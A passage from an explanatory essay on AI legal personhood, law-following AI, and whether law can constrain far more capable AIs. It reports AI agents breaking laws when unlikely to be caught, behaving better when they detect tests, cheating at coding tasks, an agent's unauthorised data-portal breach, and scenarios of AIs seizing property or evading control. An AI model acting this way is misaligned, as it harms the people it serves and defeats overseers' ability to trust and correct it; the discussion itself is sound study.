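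Most of this argument depends on the claim, drawn from the payoffs in the first game, that moderately powerful AIs without rights would almost certainly attack. If most such AIs would accept human control, giving them wealth would add a danger without removing one.

### Copies and who counts as an owner

Property law requires identifying who owns what, which is difficult when an AI can exist as a million identical copies. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count the copies, but they suggest treating those that share goals and can coordinate as a single decision-maker. They would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight, because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the balance that keeps the peace.

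Treating an AI's copies as separate owners or as a single owner causes problems either way. If each copy is a separate owner, an AI facing a lawsuit could move its money to a new copy and leave the old one with nothing. If all the copies are one owner, a single copy's mistake could bankrupt the rest, including copies that have worked for different people for years and no longer have much in common with it. One forum commenter proposed giving rights only to the first AGIs and perhaps capping their wealth.

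Leibo and colleagues suggest, as a practical starting point, that an AI with rights or duties needs an address, meaning a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and penalise it. Companies solved this problem by registering and appointing agents to receive legal papers. AIs could also register with an authority, or use a cryptographic identity. A court could then identify which AI had signed a contract, but would still have to decide what happens when that AI splits in two.

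### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, and ideally as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. Most US states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and AIs still make them too. The article cites a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

They think that granting rights too early would do little harm, because humans could still control weak AIs. It might also show that humans mean to cooperate, since they would be giving up part of the profit from AIs they could easily exploit. A later AI would then have less reason to strike first.

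One worry is that people couldn't take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if some AIs tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would quickly unite against sharing the world with AIs. They are probably right, but this weakens the signal, since a peaceful AI can't rely much on rights it might lose because of what another AI did. People also might never unite against AIs that slowly bought up everything without doing anything dramatic.

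### Legal forms an AI could take

Lawmakers could give an AI some legal rights without treating it as a human being. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle whose parts can be granted separately. They took the idea from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, in which someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI could likewise make contracts without having a vote.

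Leibo and colleagues' two main historical examples are ships and the Whanganui River. A ship's legal status mainly protects people the ship has harmed, while the river's mainly protects the river and obliges people to look after it. They imagine that a family might one day feel a similar duty towards an AI that was trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages and had advised them for decades.

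Giving an AI the legal status of a ship or a river would not do what Salib and Goldstein want. With a ship's status, an AI could only lose lawsuits, so it would have no reason to trade with anyone. A river's status would give it something closer to the right against harm, which they consider too weak. Their model is the corporation, which can own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued. But a corporation acts through people, whom a court can question, fine or imprison, and an AI that owned itself might not act through anyone.

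### State laws against AI personhood

While scholars discuss these forms, US states have started to rule them out. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that would ban AI personhood, declare that AI is not conscious, or take a related step. Four of these bills have become law.

| State | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law in force since July 2022 |
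| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Governor signed a law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Legislator proposed a bill in September 2026 |

The dates for Idaho and Tennessee come from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), and most of the other dates come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and the natural environment, and Utah's to land, plants and the weather, so neither state could copy New Zealand's river law without changing its own law.

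Bills to deny AIs personhood have come from a Republican in Oklahoma and a Democrat in Kentucky, and the sponsors seem worried mostly about companies avoiding blame, not about AIs growing rich. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that the maker of a self-driving car might otherwise blame a crash on the software, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that he also said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Adrielle Camuel's proposal in Kentucky would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

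The Regulatory Review objects that such laws settle the question permanently. That is too strong, since a legislature can repeal them. But if AIs take early grants of rights as a sign that humans want to cooperate, they may take early refusals as a sign that humans don't.

Ohio's bill conflicts most directly with Salib and Goldstein's plan. According to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*, the bill would deny AIs legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners. An AI under such a law would have no money for a court to take, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein consider dangerous. A narrower statute could address Maynard's worry by keeping companies liable for whatever their AIs do, while leaving open whether a future AI may have a bank account.

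## The case for building AI systems to follow the law

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to keep the peace out of self-interest. Supporters of legal alignment want developers to build AI systems that follow the law even when breaking it would benefit the systems more. Such a system would leave Ruth's shares alone because taking them is theft, whether or not any police force could stop it. It would do so even if it had no property of its own to protect and humans had nothing to sell it. It should also obey without fear of the consequences, though such fear could be the only reason Hanson's law-abiding robots obey.

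Legal alignment requires developers to know how to make an AI reliably follow a rule. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that developers don't yet know how to make AI agents reliably do even what their users intend. Legal alignment therefore offers more guidance on which rules an AI should obey than on how to make it obey them.

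### What law could supply

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues look to law for rules, ways to interpret them, and arrangements that let people trust someone who acts on their behalf.

An AI system built to follow the law would do so as if it were a person. A system that helps diagnose patients would meet the legal standard of care and respect the rules on informed consent, even if those rules formally bind only doctors. California's and New York's AI statutes already use a similar test when they refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

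Methods of interpreting rules matter because instructions are often vague. Suppose an AI has instructions to "respect privacy", and someone asks it to find out who runs an anonymous social media account. A legally aligned system would consider how similar cases were decided and what the instruction was meant to achieve, much as a judge would. These methods work on a company's own rules as well as on statutes.

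The arrangements come largely from agency law, which governs people who act for others. If Ruth asks a colleague to sell her car, he can't include her bicycle in the sale, and he shouldn't secretly buy the car himself. An AI assistant with access to her bank account would likewise stay within the authority she gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask her when her instructions were unclear. Agency law also covers when an agent can delegate part of a job to another agent, which AI agents might do constantly.

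### Public law or company rules

AI companies currently write most of the rules that shape how their models behave. According to a survey by Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws and ranks conflicting rules by a "chain of command". Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service. The 2026 version does not, though the survey still includes it among the documents that incorporate legal principles. It is also meant to give more guidance on what Claude should do when its values conflict.

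Both companies already refer to law, but according to the survey, developers don't specifically design today's systems to respect it. A company can mention law in a document without training a system on the relevant law and testing it for compliance. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has done, because little information about the role of law in training is public.

The survey's main argument is that law has more legitimacy than the rules a company writes for its AI. Anthropic could rewrite Claude's constitution tomorrow without asking anybody outside the company, whereas changing a statute takes a vote by legislators, whom voters can remove. People can also comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and courts and agencies often have to give reasons that others can challenge. Courts have also tested legal rules against real disputes for centuries, while the Model Spec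 explains a principle such as "uphold fairness" with a few short scenarios.

O'Keefe and colleagues add in their workshop report that people who disagree about morality can often agree about what the law is, because the law comes from a small set of written sources and courts can settle the remaining disputes. For example, Ruth's neighbour may think it wrong that Anthropic's founders are so rich and still accept that the shares are theirs.

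This argument is strongest where the choice of law hardly matters, as with fraud and theft, which are illegal nearly everywhere. For other conduct, somebody has to decide which country's laws an AI follows, which of those laws it must follow, and how it interprets them. If the developer decides, the company is again writing the rules, this time by selecting and interpreting statutes. Legislatures or courts would have to make at least the main choices for the rules to keep the legitimacy of public law.

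Some laws are also unjust. An AI built to obey American property law in 1850 would have helped return people who had escaped from slavery. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. But an AI that chooses which laws to follow loses some of the benefit of following the law, because its choices depend on its own values or its developer's. Kolt and colleagues suggest that international human rights law could override domestic law in such cases. This helps, but someone would still have to judge when a law violates those rights.

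A partial answer to the problem of unjust laws is to let the AI refuse to help without letting it break the law. Refusing is usually legal, and it does less damage than sabotage if the AI has misjudged the case. But the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made refusal illegal by commanding bystanders to help capture people who had escaped slavery.

Companies can also influence the law meant to restrain their products. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and an AI that follows a statute they obtained is still partly following company rules. The problem would grow if AIs helped make the law. Still, the industry must win votes against opponents to get a favourable statute, and it sometimes loses, as it did in most of the local ballots on data centres.

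Kolt and colleagues claim only that legal alignment is a "lower bound", necessary for safe AI but not sufficient. Many harmful things are legal. For example, an AI companion may be able to keep a lonely person talking until 3am every night without breaking the law.

Other harms appear only when many AIs do something that is harmless when one person does it. If Ruth's assistant reserves three restaurant tables and cancels two at the last minute, the restaurants lose little. If ten million assistants do so every Friday, many restaurants will be left with empty tables. Legislatures can ban the practice, and legally aligned systems would then have to stop without anyone rewriting their basic goal. This is an advantage over giving AIs a fixed list of values, but legislatures are slow, and in a fast takeoff the ban could come too late.

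### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the economic version of the idea. It compares a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training, to an employment contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled to hit targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. The formula left out something the designers wanted, and contracts often have similar gaps. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or if the peas are rotten.

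Contracts have gaps because nobody can list everything that might happen. Some of what people could list would take too much work to write down, and courts couldn't verify some of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, so better drafting can't remove them all.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot to a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around one in her path because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot that gets points only for boxes knocks it over. Courts and customs add implied terms to the worker's contract, but the robot's reward function has none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to let AIs consult outside rules in a similar way.

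They don't propose giving the robot a list of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody minds a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will stop them recovering, they mind very much. The robot would need to work out how the people around it would judge the case.

The paper also uses property rights in an unusual sense. Economists often recommend giving ownership to whoever makes the most important decisions that a contract can't cover, since an owner bears the results. For an AI, this means rewarding it for how the whole business does and not only for its own task. A photo-tagging system would then lose reward when an offensive label drove away users and advertisers. The AI would own nothing, whereas Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have property. This approach also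 does little to prevent harm that a business gets away with, because that harm doesn't reduce its profit.

In 2022 John Nay proposed that AI systems learn human values from law. His argument doesn't rely on the threat of punishment. A court opinion typically describes a situation, what somebody did and whether it was acceptable, much like the labelled examples developers use to train AI. Contracts and the rules for reading them would teach an AI how to interpret one person's vague instructions, and public law would teach it what society won't tolerate. Nay didn't endorse every current law, but he thought democratic lawmaking was the best available process for turning people's views into rules, and he wanted humans to keep control of it.

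Court records are flawed material for learning the law, however. People mostly litigate disputes they couldn't settle, so the records overrepresent hard cases. The workshop report notes that judges often deliberately omit some of their reasoning from their opinions, and that even the largest law firms' briefs frequently contain errors.

### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a policy for future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. A law-following AI serves its user but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its user and it expects to get away with it.

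AI agents that use illegal means to reach lawful goals may be the more common problem. In an example from *Superintelligence and Law*, the founder of a start-up puts three agents to work without supervision. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and the third writes forecasts for investors. They could violate terms of service, infringe a patent and commit fraud, although the founder asked for none of this.

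Suppose Ruth asks an agent to buy forty blood-pressure monitors for a free clinic from a Canadian seller, as cheaply as possible. The monitors cost $30 each, and the import duty is 10%, or $120. (The prices and customs rules are invented.) Leaving the monitors off the customs form saves the $120. If customs catches 2% of such cases and the fine is $5,000, the expected fine is $100, so a henchman leaves them off. A law-following agent pays the duty because the omission is illegal, regardless of the chance of getting caught.

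A fine above $6,000 would deter this henchman. But a more capable one might cut its chance of getting caught to 0.1%, and the fine would then have to exceed $120,000. Deterrence gets harder as AIs get better at hiding what they do, which is probably the best reason to design them to obey the law.

Insurance weakens deterrence further. If an insurer pays the damages, the threat of a lawsuit makes AI companies more careful only if the insurer charges careless companies more or requires them to change their practices. According to the workshop report, insurance against hacking doesn't seem to have improved security much.

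O'Keefe and his co-authors think the case is strongest for AI agents that work for governments. Conscience or fear of prison can stop a human official from carrying out an illegal order. An AI henchman has neither, and legal immunity or a pardon may protect whoever gave the order. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in government to show beforehand that it follows the law. A government needs clerks and police officers, or AIs that do their jobs, to expropriate property, so agents that refused illegal orders would give Ruth some protection. They would not protect her from a valid statute that cancelled her shares, because they would help carry it out.

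A commenter on an earlier forum version, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, doubted that following the law would add much, because an AI that follows human preferences would already obey any law that is obviously good in every situation. O'Keefe replied that he meant compliance with some defined set of rules, not with every law. The commenter's point is fair for an AI that really has good values, but a customs inspector can't check whether Ruth's agent has them, only whether it declared the monitors.

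Another dispute is over the status of an AI with legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. There are partial precedents, such as Spain's category of entities without legal personality, which Hernandez Delgado (2025) cites in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

Some people at the workshop worried that giving AIs legal duties would draw attention away from developers. This worry is manageable as long as the AI's duties are added to the company's. If they replaced the company's duties, companies would blame their software, as legislators in Oklahoma and Kentucky fear. Others at the workshop thought that an AI would need some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal, before anyone could fairly decide that it had broken the law. According to the workshop report, they are right, but AIs will probably need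 far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

### A purchase across a border

Ruth's order also shows that an instruction to follow the law is unclear until somebody decides which laws apply. Ruth is in the United States, the seller is in Canada and the agent may run on servers in Ireland. Lawyers use rules called conflict of laws to decide which country's law governs each issue in a dispute. Canadian law may govern what the seller can export, US law may govern what Ruth can import, and the contract may name the law that applies if half the monitors arrive broken. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could work out which laws apply from location data, contract terms and regularly updated databases of each country's law.

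A rule based only on server location would be simpler, but a company could then choose which country's law governs its agents by moving its servers. Sometimes two laws also conflict outright. One country might require the seller to hand over customer records that another forbids it to share. An agent can often satisfy two countries by following the stricter rule, but here neither rule is stricter, so it would have to decline the deal or ask a human.

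The agent also has to know which areas of law to follow. O'Keefe and his co-authors consider the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law much more important than niche rules. An agent that followed only those wouldn't smuggle the monitors, but it could miss a less familiar requirement, such as the one mentioned in Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that businesses importing medical devices register with the Food and Drug Administration. A short list of laws is easier to train and test, but it would leave out this rule, which helps keep faulty monitors away from patients.

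Some rules are unclear. Suppose customs charges no duty on goods "not for resale", and the clinic gives each patient a monitor and suggests a $5 donation. A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, would probably say that a donation is not a sale. A purposivist would ask what the exemption is for. If legislators wanted to protect local shops from untaxed competition, forty nearly free monitors are the kind of competition they were worried about, and the clinic owes $120. The agent could try to predict how a court would rule, but a prediction alone would give Ruth no reasoning she could dispute.

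An agent that can choose its method each time could always pick the one that saves Ruth money. This is a small example of the general worry that AIs will follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. More capable AIs may find loopholes that no lawyer has noticed. Some researchers call these "legal zero-days", after the undiscovered software flaws that hackers exploit.

Kolt's survey describes some defences that legal systems already have, such as professional rules that forbid lawyers from bringing frivolous claims and judges' practice of avoiding absurd readings. AIs could have similar rules, and ideally they would accept the law as a standard for their own conduct and not look for ways around it. However, an AI that respects the purpose of laws has to understand and care about much of what people value, so legal alignment then depends on the kind of alignment it was meant to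 simplify.

The agent must also decide how sure it needs to be. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the clinic owes the duty, it could ask Ruth, pay the $120 to be safe, or claim the exemption openly and let customs decide. O'Keefe and his co-authors are open to law-following AIs taking some legal risk, and claiming the exemption openly seems a reasonable risk. Developers can guarantee compliance with a few rules, for example by using software to block any customs form that doesn't match the invoice. But no software can guarantee that an agent behaved "reasonably", the standard in much of tort law.

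Perfect obedience to the law may not be desirable. Legislators write many laws expecting people to break them occasionally, and few legislators would want a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit with a dying passenger on board. The workshop report says that automatic monitoring of Europe's data protection law could lead to strict enforcement of rules that authorities rarely enforce, even where legislators never meant them to apply so strictly. This also weakens the argument from legitimacy a little, since voters who accepted a loosely enforced rule haven't necessarily agreed to strict enforcement.

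### A name and address for the agent

If the Canadian seller ships the monitors and nobody pays, it can sue only if it can find out who was behind the agent. Hadfield argues that most work on AI governance is about what the rules should be and takes for granted what she calls legal infrastructure, which makes rules usable. Registers are a large part of this infrastructure. A company has to register a name, an address and someone who will accept legal papers, so a person with a claim against it doesn't have to track down its shareholders.

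She wants similar public registration for AI agents. If the law holds users responsible for what their agents do, the register would link the seller's contract to Ruth. If agents one day become legal persons, the register would also record which assets belong to which agent. Leibo and colleagues want AIs to have an address for much the same purpose.

Registration could also work as an off switch. Businesses would face penalties for dealing with an agent without checking its registration. If the agent broke the law, the government could cancel its registration, and sellers would stop taking its orders. This would give human institutions some power over an AI that they can't physically shut down, at least while it needs to trade with businesses that obey the law. An AI that could steal what it needed, or buy it from criminals, would lose much less if its registration were cancelled.

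Hadfield also wants the most advanced models registered, as she proposed in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model is, what data and computing power went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The aim is to let officials see what companies are building, because officials now know mostly what the companies choose to tell them.

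Hadfield's remaining proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set a goal, such as ensuring that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon. Licensed private regulators would work out tests and requirements to achieve it, and each AI company would have to hire one. Hadfield hopes competition would attract the money and expertise government agencies lack.

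Companies might hire the most lenient regulator, a version of the capture that made Wernick reject licensing. Hadfield replies that a regulator that fails to meet the government's goal would lose its licence and all its customers. That threat is serious when failures are frequent and visible, as with self-driving car accidents. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first clear sign that a regulator was too lenient might be an attack.

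*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering AI agents by extending existing digital identity laws. It argues that the companies that build agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, because they would have a conflict of interest. If Anthropic ran the register, for instance, it would have to decide whether to suspend agents belonging to its own best customers.

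### Whether AI systems obey the law now

AI systems have become much better at law. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 never got above a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. Language models also share some human habits of judgement. When human jurors decide whether someone was negligent, they give more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs and how well it works, and one study found the same in language models. But a system could do well on these tests and still break the law.

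There is much less research on whether AI systems follow the law while performing other tasks. Kolt and colleagues describe this area as nascent, and several of the existing benchmarks cover only the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. They also cite a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. That study shows that AI systems can break the law, but it does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

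A useful test would give an agent real tasks in which breaking the law helps, such as Ruth's order, and record what it does as well as what it says. The test needs many runs because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next. The agent should face the tasks both with and without access to a legal database. The survey recommends testing people on comparable tasks, since they also break laws.

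Rare violations are hard to rule out by testing. An agent that breaks the law in 1% of purchases has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test purchases without a violation, so even 300 clean tests can't confidently exclude a 1% violation rate. At that rate, the agent would break the law about 10,000 times in a million purchases.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported that November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's own rules require its models to comply with the law. The breach shows that a leading company's agent can still take serious unauthorised actions outside a laboratory, though a single case can't show how common such actions are.

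Hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, so whether the agent did something that would be a crime for a human depends partly on what it meant to do. Concepts like these apply poorly to AI. Some people at the workshop thought a mental state is whatever the subject experiences. Others, whom the report calls interpretivists, would attribute whichever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. Participants were evenly split about humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI.

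Under interpretivism, investigators can at least test claims about an AI agent's intentions. If Ruth's agent leaves goods off customs forms only when it expects no inspection, an intention to evade duty explains that pattern better than carelessness does. Investigators could check whether the pattern holds by running copies of the agent through hundreds of slightly different purchases, which they could not do with a human suspect.

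The agent might also behave better when it detects a test. Even if it can't detect tests, training it to pass them can teach it to avoid only the violations they catch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economic version of this problem. A school that pays teachers by exam results gets more exam practice and less of the teaching that exams don't measure, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about rewarding an AI for its score on a compliance benchmark, and to keep some tests out of training.

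Kolt's survey also recommends monitoring AI systems after release and setting up a way to report when they break the law. Such reports would have to arrive quickly to be very useful. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September.

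## The case that law cannot protect humans from far more capable AIs

Ruth, the nurse with ten Anthropic shares, could lose them in two ways. An AI might take them when nobody can stop it. Or she might lose them to a tax, a bad contract or clever persuasion, even if every person and every AI obeyed the law. These losses need separate treatment because a better statute might prevent the lawful one but would not stop the theft. Sceptics about law often conflate the two.

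### When AIs break the law

*On Owning Galaxies*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, disputes the idea that people will one day trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. It argues that property always rests on force, whether the owner's or a state's. Ownership records are database entries, and people with enough power already ignore them. A superintelligence would be stronger than any government, so the records would restrain it only if it wanted them to.

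In the post's best example, which doesn't require a hostile AI, the chief executive of an AI company has made a superintelligence loyal to him alone, and the board uses its legal right to dismiss him. According to the post, he probably wouldn't leave. If the AI were loyal to nobody, showing it a document that put the board in charge would work no better.

The argument requires an AI to have a motive as well as superior strength. A surgeon could kill an anaesthetised patient, but hardly any surgeon wants to. The motive in the post comes from a thought experiment in which readers imagine being the superintelligence and choosing whether to keep the universe or hand it to the lesser species that built them and might later replace them. This shows what a human might choose, but developers train AIs, and an AI's wishes could be quite unlike ours. As one commenter objected, a lot depends on how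 the AI is misaligned.

Another commenter questioned whether property depends on superior force, citing the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animal contests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal gains 10 points by holding a territory and loses 30 by losing a fight. If every animal defends a territory it reached first and leaves one it reached second, each gets 5 points on average. An animal that always fights still gets 10 when it arrives first, but when it arrives second it has to fight the owner, and with even odds it loses 10 on average. Its overall average is zero, so it does worse than the animals that respect ownership. But an animal that always won without injury would get 10 points every time by fighting. The convention works between rivals of similar strength, and a superintelligence would be far stronger than Ruth.

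AIs of similar strength might therefore respect each other's property and still ignore a human's, as Yudkowsky argued against Hanson. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* makes this argument at more length. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether there will be several comparable AIs, since one might pull ahead, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They don't expect the AIs, if there are several, to see theft from humans as a sign that the thief would steal from other AIs, just as people who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief.

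Assadi replies to this sort of argument that each AI would worry about being the next victim. That worry depends on AIs being unsure about each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could remove much of the doubt. AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. This weakens Assadi's argument but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows whether very capable AIs could judge each other that reliably.

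Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice also make the big decisions, by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but the humans would surely end up with nearly all the power. The example is a convincing illustration of how unstable such a law would be. However, nobody designed those humans to look after mice, whereas AI companies are at least trying to make AIs that serve people. If the companies succeeded, the law might last, but mostly because the AIs were aligned.

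Yudkowsky still thinks law has a use. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with a conventional airstrike. He agrees that law rests on force, but he thinks the force of a well-run state differs from a bandit's because people can predict it and avoid it, for example by paying their taxes.

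States can overpower AI companies, so they could enforce a ban on building superintelligence even though they could not enforce laws against a superintelligence itself. The ban would have to cover every country, since Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built in a data centre in Iceland would kill people everywhere. His pessimism about controlling AI is therefore an argument for using law before a superintelligence exists.

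### Scott Alexander's reply

The post named the blogger Scott Alexander as "perhaps" one of the people who take galaxy ownership seriously. But his essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* had called the futures in which oligarchs keep control a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. In the comments, he agreed that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned, but he defended the idea that property could survive as one possibility among many.

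Alexander thinks AI might remain aligned, as he believes it partly is now, by following its company's published rules as the company intended them. He expects such rules to tell an AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board, which might later include the government. He doubts there will be time to change this approach between an AI that works like a good remote employee and a superintelligence. Present institutions could then survive into the new era, because the people in charge would mostly be rich and want to keep them, and a revolution would be as hard to organise as usual.

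A chief executive might still change the rules in secret. Alexander thinks this would take many accomplices. The executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were loyal and extremely competent. They would probably need months to retrain every important model, without anyone else in the company asking questions or alerting the government. The executive would also need a big enough lead over other companies and countries that they couldn't stop him. Alexander compares him to a hospital's chief executive trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

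One commenter answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Alexander replied that Stalin had his critics killed, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had failed to stop earlier alignment teams from criticising him, leaving and founding competitors. Another commenter suggested splitting the plot into steps that each look harmless. For example, an executive could keep the key that authenticates the official rules and a way to update the website that publishes them, then replace the rules at the last moment.

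Another reply was that the whole company might align the AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. This objection is stronger because nobody would have to hide the plan from colleagues. An AI company's employees might gain a great deal from such an AI, whereas hospital staff gain nothing from poisoning patients.

The need for accomplices will also shrink if AIs take over more of the work. Alexander considers this but says such plots need implausible assumptions about who has which permissions. Companies are already handing a lot of work to AIs, however. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who wrote in December 2025 that Claude had written all his contributions to it over the previous thirty days. With fewer employees involved, limits on permissions may end up protecting the public more than employees' consciences do.

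Other critics denied that AIs follow their published rules, because models cheat at programming tasks. A defender answered that training rewards this cheating, so models learn not to apply the rules to those tasks. If so, the cheating doesn't show a general disregard for rules, but a company could accidentally reward theft in the same way.

The post also argues that OpenAI's rules, which tell models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", contradict the hope that AIs would uphold property. The contradiction is only partial, because an AI can refrain from taking Ruth's shares without pursuing anyone who does. But Ruth also needs someone to pursue the thief, and if the thief is a superintelligence, that would have to be another AI instructed to do so.

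Even in Alexander's more hopeful future, shareholders may have little power. He helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which a small oversight committee ends up controlling the most powerful AIs. A reader thought the committee had replaced the shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander quoted the ending, where people with the right AI investments become fantastically rich but still rank below the few who control the AIs. In that future, Ruth could keep her shares only if the committee allowed it.

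Another participant thought a small group in control might divide the AI's services according to shareholdings, either because the board felt responsible to shareholders or because shares were an obvious basis for an agreement. He put the chance of a split among all shareholders at around 1% to 2%. A critic replied that conspirators would more naturally take equal shares for themselves. Either way, Ruth would not have much of a right, since she would depend on the group's goodwill and could not make a claim against the group.

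### When everyone obeys the law

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because they need people to function. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and willing cooperation, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote.

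If AIs replace human workers, people lose their wages and strikes put less pressure on employers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that keep human staff lose business to competitors that use AIs. The successful companies can then spend their money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect themselves.

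In the milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme version, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth lives on investments whose income grows by 5% a year, while AI demand raises the price of housing and electricity by 8% a year. After 25 years, nobody has taken any of her investments and her income is 3.4 times what it was, but it buys only about half as much housing and electricity.

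Legal alignment would not prevent this, because an AI can outbid Ruth for electricity without breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. The criticism is fair, because a gradual decline would give people time to notice, and voters who had lost their jobs might well demand an interruption. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such demands, but they don't show that the companies would succeed.

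Property could also slow the decline. If most people owned enough shares, dividends could replace wages and companies would still have human customers to please. But people can receive income from a company without controlling it. Anthropic's public shareholders together cannot outvote its founders, so they couldn't make it keep human staff or stop lobbying.

Kulveit also criticizes economists for taking secure property rights as given in most of their models. In practice, he writes, a right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. Enforcing it takes a state with a monopoly on violence, the ability to monitor what is going on, and the will to act independently. A state could lose that ability and that will even while everyone obeyed the law. For instance, its officials might no longer understand the transactions they police, or might be afraid to offend the AI companies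 that pay most of the taxes.

He uses arithmetic to show the danger of hidden assumptions. If a forecast needs ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. Still, a forecast that Ruth's shares will make her rich assumes that somebody will keep enforcing her claim to them, and we can't tell from the model whether anybody will.

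### Taxes, bargains and persuasion

A lawful tax could take Ruth's home without singling her out. In a forum exchange about AI and property, one commenter imagined AIs as radical followers of the economist Henry George who would tax away the rental value of land. The commenter's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so the tax would be far more than a human tenant or owner could pay. AIs might also tax atoms, including the carbon in people's bodies.

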